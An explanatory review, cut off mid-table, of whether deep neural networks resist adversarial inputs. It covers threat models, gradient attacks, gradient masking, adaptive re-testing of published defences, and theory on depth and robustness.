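# Are deep neural networks a defence against adversarial inputs?

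## What are adversarial inputs, and why propose deep learning as a defence?

An adversarial input is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. In a common example, an image-recognition model correctly labels a photograph of a panda, then mislabels it after an attacker changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a mathematical study of a common design for image recognition, uses the same example. Researchers were still trying to explain the effect twelve years after it was first reported in such networks.

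The alteration can also be plainly visible. *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026) describes black-and-white stripes that could make a vehicle or robot misjudge its distance from an obstacle.

This weakness has drawn the most attention in deep neural networks. Some people also propose these networks as the remedy, arguing that a richer model trained on a wider range of data should be harder to trick. Whether that is right depends on what "richer", "wider" and "harder" mean, so these terms need to be defined first.

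### Networks, layers and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes of object, consists of pictures this size.

A neural network computes its answer in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result, replaces any negative result with zero and passes the list on. The network as a whole is a chain, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, write as

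φ(x) = φ_K(φ_{K−1}(… φ_1(x) …)),

where x is the input and K the number of layers. The step that replaces negatives with zero looks trivial, but without it the whole chain would collapse into a single multiplication and extra layers would add nothing. The last layer produces one score per class, and the highest score wins.

Depth is the number of layers in a network, and width is the number of units, or separate outputs, in a layer. Capacity is the total number of parameters, meaning weights and constants. Depth and capacity often grow together in practice, but a shallow network with very wide layers can have more parameters than a deep, narrow one.

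During training, a number called the loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. The gradient of the loss measures how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and training uses it to adjust the weights in many small steps that reduce the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which pixels to brighten or darken to increase the loss.

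### What the attacker may know and do

Calling a model "robust" means little without a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may change. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical one. The attacker wants the model to output either any wrong label or one particular wrong label, and knows the network's design, parameters and gradients, as well as the defence. The attacker may add a change δ of size at most ε to the input, but may not alter the training data or the model.

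That limit is the perturbation budget. Much image research caps the change to each pixel value separately. With a budget of 8/255, all the values may change at once, each moving up or down by at most 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3% of the range. Other work caps the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, which lets an attacker change a few pixels by a large amount. A result under one measure doesn't carry over to the other.

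The small budget is a research convention that attackers have no reason to follow. *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli's history of the field, calls it a misconception that adversarial inputs should involve the smallest possible change. A criminal trying to get past a filter would rather fool it by a wide margin than keep the change small.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker lacks that access and may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also recognises "grey-box" attacks between the two, such as those where the attacker knows the model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access, but NIST studies white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker always knows something about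 the system. For example, anyone attacking an animal recogniser knows that it takes in pixels and was trained on pictures of animals.

Two percentages describe a defended model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that it classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the models in RobustBench, a public ranking of defended image classifiers. The most robust one on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%. The robust accuracy holds for that collection, budget and set of attacks. It doesn't show how the model would perform at a budget of 16/255 or against stripes.

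### Altered inputs, poisoned training and plain bad luck

The term "bad data" often covers both adversarial inputs and data poisoning, which have different causes. Adversarial inputs, in the sense used here, reach a model after it has been trained and put into use. Security researchers call their use evasion. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. The attacker in the threat model above could carry out evasion but not data poisoning.

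In natural distribution shift, inputs differ from the training data without any attacker, for example because of fog or a new camera. ntv's *KI scheitert oft an simplen Silhouetten* (2026) seems to describe such a case. It reports that people reliably recognise a cat from a rough silhouette, while the more than 200 models in a recent study often had trouble with such shapes.

The right remedy depends on whether the problem is natural shift or an attack. Training a network on photographs taken in fog can prepare it for fog, but an attacker searches for whatever the training left out, which may look nothing like weather. Zhao (2026) makes this point formally in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, noting that a guarantee of robustness may need a threat model that natural shift does not imply.

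The border between accidental errors and attacks is not always sharp. In the University of Florida work, repeated patterns in the surroundings can disturb distance estimates even without an attacker, and an attacker can manipulate such a pattern to choose the error.

### Why tiny changes add up

It seems odd that changing each pixel by 3% could matter when a photograph is still recognisable after much greater distortion from a cheap lens. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposes an explanation that starts with a model much simpler than a deep network.

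Take a classifier that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. Its score is w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and it answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Adding a change δ to the image adds w·δ to the score. The attacker who wants a higher score raises every pixel that has a positive weight and lowers every pixel that has a negative one, each by the full budget ε. Every term of the sum then pushes the same way. With 3,072 pixel values, weights of size 0.01 and a budget of 8/255, the score moves by

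3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

An image that scored −0.5, a fairly clear dog, now scores +0.46.

If a coin toss decides the direction of each pixel's change and everything else stays the same, most of the changes cancel. Their combined effect is typically about √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.017, and the image is still classified as a dog. Both altered images differ from the original by exactly the same amount at every pixel, yet the deliberate change has about 55 times the effect of the random one. The gap widens with the size of the picture, because the effect of the deliberate change grows with the number of pixel values, while that of the random change grows only with its square root. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the ratio is about 388.

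Real networks show the same contrast. Szegedy and colleagues tested a small network with two hidden layers (layers between input and output) on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Tailored changes with an average size of 0.058 made the network misclassify all its training images, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. So tests with random noise, even heavy noise, are a poor guide to how a model will perform against an attacker.

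A deep network has no single list of weights that shows how each pixel affects the output, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels can be used instead. Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method computes that gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a two-class linear model, no other change of at most ε per pixel raises the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and the error rose to 99%. They used a large ε of 0.25, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them.

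It is less clear how far the linear account explains deep networks. A network built from the layers described above is linear only in patches, with a bend wherever a unit switches to or from zero. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lay in different patches, although the linear account assumes they share one, and that the path between them crossed more bends than a path in a random direction. The arithmetic shows that many inputs and evenly spread weights are enough to make a model fragile, but not that they are the only causes of fragility in a deep network.

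### How the weakness came to light

Spam filters were an early target of adversarial inputs. By 2004 researchers had shown that adding a few well-chosen words typical of legitimate mail could get a spam message past a linear filter. Many then hoped that nonlinear models would hold up better. Biggio and Roli cite a 2013 example in which Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the files through. Šrndić and Laskov suspected that the model's transformation of its inputs was too complicated to invert.

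The real reason was that their attack suited linear models. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), a 2013 conference paper later posted online, used the nonlinear models' own gradients to attack them. The detectors counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. A linear model missed almost every malicious file after 5 to 10 additions. Neural networks with one hidden layer at first looked much safer, because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, which left the gradient close to zero and stalled the search near its start. When the researchers added a term to the attack that drew each file towards known harmless ones, the search no longer stalled and the networks failed too.

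Šrndić and Laskov later used the same kind of attack to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

Szegedy and colleagues instead came to the problem by trying to understand what deep networks had learned. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network change its label. Biggio and Roli report that Szegedy's group expected the background or the object's shape to change, but the changes were almost invisible. The search succeeded on every image they tried, including images for AlexNet, an eight-layer network that was then among the best. In one set, every altered image was labelled "ostrich".

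They also found that attacks built against one network can fool another, which made the problem a practical one. They trained two digit-reading networks on separate halves of a data set and built attacks against the first. Those attacks gave the second network an error rate of 5.9%, which rose to 43% when they enlarged the changes to size 0.1. Random noise of that size caused an error rate under 3%. An attacker without access to a model can therefore train a substitute, attack that, and try the results on the real target.

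### The proposal, in three claims

Deep learning may seem a strange choice of defence given this history. The proposal makes three separate claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that networks with many layers are harder to fool than networks with few. It comes from the old hope about nonlinear models and has a respectable argument behind it. Goodfellow and colleagues note that deep networks can at least represent functions that resist attack, while shallow linear models cannot.

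Another claim is that training on varied images, and on data from several kinds of sensor such as cameras and radar, makes a network more robust. This variety comes from the world or from standard alterations, such as shifting a picture sideways. In adversarial training, by contrast, developers alter the model's training examples to find versions it currently gets wrong, then train it on those. Alhajjar (2022) recommends adversarial training in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper on threats to NATO missions.

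The last claim is about using networks for a different purpose, to protect other networks. A protecting network can flag a suspect input, or clean it before the main classifier receives it. Bunzel lists both methods among the established types of defence.

Successful systems usually combine depth, capacity, varied data and adversarial training. If a large, deep network resists adversarial inputs after adversarial training on extra data, any of these four factors could be the reason.

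A defence can be useful without giving complete protection. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting a model's accuracy against attacks of growing strength. A model whose accuracy falls slowly is better than one whose accuracy collapses at once, even if both eventually reach zero. A defence also makes an attack harder if it forces the attacker to paint a visible pattern on a wall when an invisible change used to be enough. However, NIST describes many defences in the field as empirical and limited, adopted because they appear to work, and warns that new attack techniques may defeat them.

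## How is resistance measured, and why do defences fail when tested again?

A model's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs on which no change within the budget causes an error. Nobody can measure it by trying every change. A budget of 8/255 lets each of the 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 picture take up to 17 whole brightness levels, which makes about 10^3,780 possible pictures. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, so no known method does it quickly in general.

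Researchers measure resistance by attacking the model and counting the images it still classifies correctly. Suppose an attack causes errors on 40 of 100 test images. The true robust accuracy is then at most 60%, because some of the other 60 images may have harmful versions that the attack missed. A better attack could find them and lower the figure, so robust accuracy measured this way is only an upper bound. Counting only the images for which researchers can prove that no harmful change exists gives a lower bound, usually a much looser one.

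The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the fast gradient sign method's step many times, and after each step it moves any pixel value that has changed by more than the budget back to the limit.

Measured resistance depends heavily on the attack's settings. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested a group of networks whose designers had trained them to disagree with one another. The designers had reported 48% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against small perturbations, using attacks of only 10 steps. Tripling the step size lowered the same networks' accuracy to 26%, and running 250 steps lowered it to 10%. Repeated runs and a different kind of search reduced it to zero.

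### Gradient masking

Taking more attack steps doesn't help if the gradient is useless. Gradient masking makes a defence look robust by spoiling the gradient that attacks use to find errors, without removing the errors. The PDF detectors with nearly flat scores were an early case.

For example, suppose a two-class model scores the right class 5 points above the wrong one. The standard loss converts these scores into probabilities, giving the wrong class about 0.7%, and the gradient is proportional to that probability. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the label the model gives to any image, so the model is exactly as robust as before. But the lead grows to 500 points, and the wrong class's probability falls to about 10^−217, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient is then also zero, so PGD stays where it started and the model appears to resist the attack.

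In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that almost every entry in the gradients of a published CIFAR-10 defence was zero. Dividing the model's scores by a constant was enough to make the PGD attack far more effective.

Randomness can also mask gradients, since a defence that adds fresh noise to each input gives a different gradient every time. Steps that round numbers or make the output jump abruptly can mask gradients too.

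### Attacks made for the defence

The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. If the defence adds noise, for example, the tester can average the gradient over many runs.

Carlini (2018), in *Evaluation and Design of Robust Neural Network Defenses*, had already broken 14 proposed defences, and researchers took the lesson seriously. According to Tramèr and colleagues, designers tested almost no new defences with adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all by 2020. Yet Tramèr and colleagues substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 recent defences they chose from three leading conferences. They chose the papers to illustrate different ideas rather than at random, but they reported on every defence they picked. The designers of 12 acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the other one did not reply.

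Many of the original tests had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. The re-tests required only existing techniques and a closer look at each design. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated.

The same mistake appears in research on privacy, where attackers try to reconstruct a model's training data. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that attacks with simple adaptations recovered substantially more private information from models that had looked safe under fixed attacks.

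### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Tailored attacks take expert time, and their results are hard to compare across defences, so Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a loss that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, which defeats the trick described above. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly after the previous attacks.

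Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It gave lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They offered it as a "minimal test" for new defences, without claiming it was the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench, the public ranking, uses AutoAttack as its standard test and also lists any lower score that another attack has produced. It excludes models that have zero gradients, use random steps, or solve an optimisation problem for each input. Croce and colleagues argue that such features often make standard attacks fail without improving robustness much. The exclusions make the ranking more reliable, but an AutoAttack score for an excluded kind of model deserves less trust than the scores on the list.

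### Output codes: from 57% to under 5%

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed error-correcting codes from communications engineering. An ordinary ten-class network has ten outputs, and the target for each class is a 1 in one position and 0s elsewhere, so any two targets differ in only two positions. Verma and Swami instead gave each class a longer pattern of +1s and −1s. With 32 values, any two patterns differ in 16 positions, so an attacker should have to change many outputs to turn one class into another. They also split the outputs among separate networks, so that a change that fooled one would not necessarily fool the rest.

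On CIFAR-10, they reported 89.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 57.4% under PGD at a budget of about 8/255. Under the same attack, an undefended network reached 7.0% and a much larger network with adversarial training reached 47.0%. The conference's summary review, published by NeurIPS (2019), called the results "very promising". The Army Research Laboratory, where both authors worked, promoted the method for military vehicles and networks in the U.S. Army's *Army scientists train machine learning models to wrangle dirty data* (2020). The article quotes Swami as saying that the model did "two to eight times better" under attack. Its accuracy under PGD was about eight times that of the undefended network, but only 1.2 times that of the adversarially trained one.

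Verma and Swami plotted accuracy against the budget and argued that the fall to near zero at large budgets was evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from the same plot, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, an attacker can turn every picture the same grey. A model must then give every picture the same answer, which is right about one time in ten if there are ten equally common classes. The attack must therefore have missed some of the model's errors.

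The cause was in the code, which squashed the outputs into a narrow range and then took logarithms more than once, making the arithmetic unstable. When Tramèr and colleagues left those steps out of the gradient calculation, accuracy at the original budget fell below 20%. A more thorough search reduced it to below 5%, less than the 7.0% that Verma and Swami had measured for a network with no defence.

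The idea may still have some value. In *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, Philippon and Gagné (2023) changed the design and tested it with adaptive attacks from the start. Their claim is much smaller than the one made in 2019. They found the new design more robust than ordinary ensembles of networks, and adversarial training improved it further.

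### Many layers voting: from 62% to 11%

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, found that an attack on the final output of a 152-layer network had little effect on its earlier layers. When an altered picture of a dog made the network classify it as a car, small classifiers attached to the intermediate layers still mostly labelled it a dog.

They turned this into a defence by combining the class scores from different layers. The method first adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate. It then takes the third-highest score for each class instead of the average, so an attacker has to manipulate the scores from several layers. The network also receives each picture at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts.

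Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, both at 8/255 and without adversarial training. The best-ranked models at the time, which used adversarial training, had 73.7% and 42.7%. The 72% was measured on only 128 test images, so its margin of error is roughly 8 points either way.

There were two reasons to take the result seriously. The model had been tested with the version of AutoAttack meant for models with random steps, though RobustBench does not accept such models. Attacks that started from a blank image also produced recognisable features of the target class, as they do with models known to be robust.

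Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first checked whether the original attack was strong enough to test the defence. They retrained the model's last layer so that every image had a harmful version nearby, then ran the attack. It found a harmful version only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to judge the real defence. Both the random noise and the voting rule were masking gradients. To get around this, they averaged out the noise and replaced the voting rule with a plain average while searching for harmful changes, then tried the resulting images on the complete defence.

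| Test at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adaptive attacks, worst result per image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Zhang and colleagues measured these figures on 100 test images, using models they trained with the public code. They could not test the 72% version because its designers had not released it.

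An earlier version of the re-test put the defence's accuracy near zero, but its attack contained an error. The attack ran in rounds and measured each round's changes from the previous round's result instead of from the original picture, so after 20 rounds a pixel value could have moved by 160/255. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) pointed out the error, and the testers acknowledged it and corrected their results. Fort, one of the defence's designers, also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger model that used all 54 of its available layer outputs, which is again an upper bound.

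Fort and Lakshminarayanan's observation about the layers held for attacks aimed at the final output, but the defence based on it gave much less protection once the attacker targeted all the voting layers together.

### What to check before believing a figure

Besides the budget and the data set, a reader should look at the number of test images. The re-tests suggest several further checks:

- Accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the budget is large enough to turn every picture grey. If it doesn't, the attack is missing errors.
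- The testers should have run the attack for longer, and from several starting points, until the figure stopped falling.
- An attack with full access should do at least as well as one that uses only the outputs or that someone built on another model. If the attack with less access wins, gradient masking is likely.
- The attack should succeed on a modified model that is certain to have errors within reach.
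- Someone should have designed an attack for this particular defence, preferably someone other than its inventors. AutoAttack alone does not meet this condition.
- A separate program should have confirmed that the final images stay within the budget. Zhang and colleagues adopted this check after their own mistake.

A defence that passes all of these tests may still fail against attacks that nobody has tried. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, found no single procedure that deals with gradient masking in every kind of system.

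### Is accuracy at 8/255 the right measure?

Adversarial training has survived re-testing far better than the defences above. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several attacks that each look for the smallest change that causes an error, and kept the smallest change that any attack found for each image. They built the combination using 17 defended models and tried it on 13 others. At the standard budgets for changes to each pixel value, it lowered accuracy by 0.2 points less than AutoAttack on average. A new search that takes a fair amount of computation therefore left the headline accuracy figures almost unchanged. However, it used only gradient-based attacks, and Scionis and colleagues warn that it cannot fairly judge defences that mask gradients. This problem may affect adversarial training too, since *Auto-ART* cites work that found masking in TRADES,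 a common variant, under some settings.

Smallest-change attacks also show how accuracy falls as the budget grows, which makes the usual single figure look less adequate. Scionis and colleagues varied the limit on the straight-line distance between images, and 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Rankings also depended on how change was measured, and the model that ranked first for limits on each pixel value was in the bottom half under every other measure. The results of *MultiRobustBench* (2023), which ranks models against several types of attack, also suggest that a single figure is inadequate. *Auto-ART* reports that the 16 models in that study did worse than random guessing when each faced the attack that damaged it most.

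Critics disagree about what is wrong with the standard budget. Croce and colleagues accept that resistance to small changes is necessary but not sufficient, which suggests that the budget is too narrow. Fort argues that it can be too generous, because some changes within 8/255 alter what people see. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience attacked pictures of a house and of the sea, with a short list of possible labels. Most people chose "road" for the house and "mountain" for the sea, as the model had. These two pictures show that this can happen, but not how often. Zhang and colleagues found that some, but not all, of their successful changes looked meaningful.

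Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a way to measure resistance without an attack. It compares where an image has strong edges with where the model's gradient is strongest, on the theory that robust models respond to the real structure of an image. Using a few public images per model, it put about 84% of pairs of models in the same order as attack-based tests did, compared with 50% for guessing. It ranked 14 models in 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one model.

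Because the measure is fast, it is useful for deciding which models to test first. But Wang and colleagues had to judge it against attack-based rankings, which they consider incomplete, and they have no general theory linking it to robustness. The voting-layers defence is a reason for caution, because its gradients also followed recognisable shapes, yet its accuracy under adaptive attack was 11%.

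## In theory, do more layers make a network harder to fool?

The best theoretical argument for deep networks is that, unlike a linear model, they can distinguish between pictures without responding to small changes in them. The score of the linear classifier described earlier has the same slope everywhere. If no small change to one training picture affects the score, all the weights must be zero, and then every picture gets the same score. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the score of a network with a hidden layer can be flat around each training picture and still differ from one picture to the next.

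Goodfellow and colleagues base their argument on the universal approximation theorem. Under this theorem, a network with one hidden layer can match any continuous function as closely as desired if the layer has enough units. This is a good reason to have a hidden layer, but not to add more. As they acknowledge, the theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will find the right function. Ordinary training only reduces errors on the training pictures, and a network can make few errors on those even if its output changes sharply when they are altered slightly.

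### Robust networks that training misses

In *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) proved that training can fail to find a robust network even when one exists. They studied networks with one hidden layer and training examples that were not too similar to one another.

They first built a robust network by hand, with one hidden unit for each training example. Each unit's weights match its example, and a negative constant keeps the unit at zero unless the input is close to that example. To change the label of any training example, an attacker has to move it a substantial part of the way towards another.

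Once it has fitted every example, however, gradient training tends towards networks that separate the classes clearly while keeping their weights and constants small overall. Vardi and colleagues proved that, for small enough training sets, all such networks are fragile, no matter how wide they are. One small change, added to the examples of one class and subtracted from those of the other, flips the label the network gives every example.

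A made-up case shows how this can happen. Suppose there are 1,000 training pictures of 3,072 values each, with 500 in each class, all at right angles to one another and of length √3,072 ≈ 55. The hand-built network tolerates any change shorter than about 13.9. Another network also classifies every picture correctly, with only two hidden units and far smaller weights and constants overall. One unit responds equally to all 500 pictures of the first class and raises the score, while the other responds to the second class and lowers it. An attacker can take any picture, subtract a thousandth of every picture in its own class and add a thousandth of every picture in the other class. This change has a length of only 1.75, but it brings the score to zero because each unit adds up 500 tiny contributions. Making the change slightly larger flips the label. The linear classifier was fragile for the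 same reason.

Real pictures are not at right angles to one another, and the theorem covers only training sets that are small compared with the number of input values. But in experiments, the same kind of change flipped almost all the labels in much larger training sets, and widening the network did not help.

The theorem does not cover deeper networks. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) gives a broader result that applies to any network design fixed in advance. For infinitely many classification problems, stable and accurate networks exist, but training a fixed design produces a network that is either unstable or inaccurate. Choosing a deeper design in advance does not prevent this for those problems.

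Changing the training may help more than adding layers. *Feature Purification* (2020) analyses a type of data on which no linear classifier is robust. A network with one hidden layer can learn a robust solution for this data through adversarial training, but not through ordinary training.

### How layers can multiply a change

Adding layers could also make a network easier to fool, because each layer can enlarge a change it receives from the one before. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. A simple calculation gives an upper limit on this constant.

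Let W be a layer's table of weights, and let its norm ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which it can stretch any list of numbers, measured by straight-line length. If two inputs x and y enter the layer, then

‖Wx − Wy‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖x − y‖.

The constants that the layer adds cancel out in the difference, and replacing negative values with zero never moves two numbers further apart. The distance between the inputs therefore grows by a factor of at most ‖W‖. The same holds for the next layer, so for K layers

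Lipschitz constant ≤ ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖.

If every layer has a norm of 1.2, the limit is about 6.2 after 10 layers and about 9,100 after 50. If every layer has a norm of 1, the limit is 1 at any depth. With norms below 1, the limit shrinks as layers are added, to about 0.005 after 50 layers of norm 0.9, but so do the differences between a cat and a dog.

An upper limit on the Lipschitz constant guarantees that sufficiently small changes to a picture can't flip its label. Suppose a two-class network gives a picture a score of 1, and the label changes when the score reaches zero. If the limit is 6.2, no change shorter than 0.16 can flip the label. If the limit is 9,100, the guarantee covers only changes shorter than 0.00011, which makes it useless in practice.

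A network's actual sensitivity may be far below the limit, so a useless guarantee does not mean that the network is fragile. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two numbers by 1.2 and the second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a norm of 1.2, so the limit is 1.44, but together the layers multiply both numbers by 0.6.

In deep networks, the product of the layers' norms can be far larger than the true Lipschitz constant. *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) works out the true constant, up to a fixed factor, for very wide networks with random weights and no added constants. (ReLU replaces negative values with zero.) The true constant grows in proportion to √ln(eL), where L is the number of hidden layers, so going from 10 to 50 hidden layers raises it by only about 22%. A typical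 square weight table in these networks has a norm of about 2.8, so the same 40 extra layers multiply the product of norms by about 10^18. The proof requires a width that rises with the sixth power of the depth, which is far beyond anything practical. Still, the result shows that a huge product of norms is weak evidence of fragility.

Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's outputs across a group of examples to a standard size. If those outputs are close to zero, the rescaling multiplies them by a large number. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) proved in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that sensitivity can then grow exponentially with depth, even if every weight table has a norm of 1 and so stretches nothing.

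Soleymani and colleagues chose the weights to produce this worst case, so the theorem does not mean that ordinary trained networks behave this way. The theorem also treats the whole group of examples as the input. Networks in use normally rescale with stored averages instead, which makes the step a fixed multiplication that should be counted in the layer's norm. In the experiments, though, noise that introduced new patterns into an image reduced accuracy much more than equally strong noise that only recombined patterns already present, which suggests that the effect has some practical relevance.

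### Networks with random weights

Training usually starts from random weights, and random networks are much easier to analyse than trained ones. A linear classifier with random weights w has adversarial inputs very close to a given picture x. The shortest change that brings its score to zero has length |w·x| / ‖w‖. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given picture, so w·x is small and this length is typically around ‖x‖/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a picture with 3,072 values, that is about 1.8% of ‖x‖.

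*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) proved that random ReLU networks with several layers still have this weakness. Around any given input, such a network behaves almost like a random linear function. Its gradient barely changes over a region that extends well past the nearest point where the label flips. A single step along the gradient, again of length at most a constant times ‖x‖/√d, is therefore very likely to flip the label.

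The theorem has several conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve, and the layers have no added constants.
- The number of layers stays fixed as the input grows.
- The narrowest layer is not too narrow compared with the widest.

The constant in the theorem grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the result becomes weaker for deeper networks. The actual distance to an adversarial input may or may not grow with depth. Bartlett and colleagues say they do not know how sensitivity changes between a fixed depth and a very large one.

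If the number of layers is large enough compared with the input size, a random network computes almost the same output for every input. It then has no adversarial inputs, but it also can't distinguish between classes such as cats and dogs.

Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers networks that use functions other than ReLU. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) extends the result to convolutional networks, which reuse the same small set of weights across a whole picture. It allows any fixed depth and any width. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* adds that one gradient step is enough to fool such networks, and that the required change is essentially as small as possible. Its proof also needs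 a fixed depth, and widths that don't increase too much between layers.

These theorems assume random weights, so they don't describe trained networks. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether training preserves the nearly linear behaviour. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* reports that adversarially trained networks tended to behave more linearly than ordinary ones. Near-linearity alone can't be what makes a network fragile, since the output of a linear function with a gentle slope changes little when its input changes slightly.

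### The starting weights can reverse the effect of depth

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, found that depth can appear to help or hurt depending on how large the random starting weights are. They compared several common ways of setting these weights, including LeCun initialisation, which gives the weights in a layer of m units a variance of 1/m, and He initialisation, which uses 2/m. He initialisation doubles the variance to make up for ReLU, which removes about half of a signal's energy in every layer.

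Their measure of robustness is the average change in a network's output when its input moves a short distance in a random direction. For LeCun initialisation, their upper limit on this change includes the factor (1/√2)^(L−2), where L is the number of layers. This factor shrinks as layers are added, reaching 1/16 at ten layers, so depth improves robustness by this measure. For He initialisation, the factor is absent and another part of the limit rises with depth, so adding layers makes the network less robust. In experiments with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers, the average change moved in the predicted directions.

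These results have limited bearing on attacks. They concern random changes to the input, which are a poor guide to deliberate ones, and the theory for deep networks assumes that training hardly changes the weights.

The apparent benefit of LeCun initialisation may also come largely from scale. Bartlett and colleagues note that rescaling the weights of a ReLU network that has no added constants doesn't alter the relative size of the change needed to flip a label. Before training, a LeCun network is a He network with all its scores multiplied by the same small number. The two networks give every picture the same label, and the same attacks fool both, but the LeCun network looks much steadier because its scores are smaller. The fading signal also makes deep LeCun networks hard to train.

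The harm under He initialisation is also less certain than it sounds. For a closely related initialisation, Zhu and colleagues compare their upper limit on the harm with two others published in 2021. One of those rises exponentially with depth and the other polynomially. In the new limit, the part that depends on depth almost vanishes if the layers are wide enough. The predicted harm has shrunk as the proofs have improved, so when an upper limit rises with depth, the rise may be due more to the proof than to the network.

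### The law of robustness

The most influential theoretical result on this subject concerns the number of parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, considered networks that fit training labels containing some randomness, and fit them more closely than the pictures alone would allow. Such a network has memorised part of the noise. They proved that for n training examples with d values each, and a network with p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least roughly

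√(nd / p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on how closely the network fits the noise. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant around 1, therefore takes about n × d parameters. Merely passing through the n points takes only about n.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values, so n × d is about 154 million. Taken literally, the formula gives these minimum values:

| Parameters | Minimum Lipschitz constant, roughly |
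|---|---|
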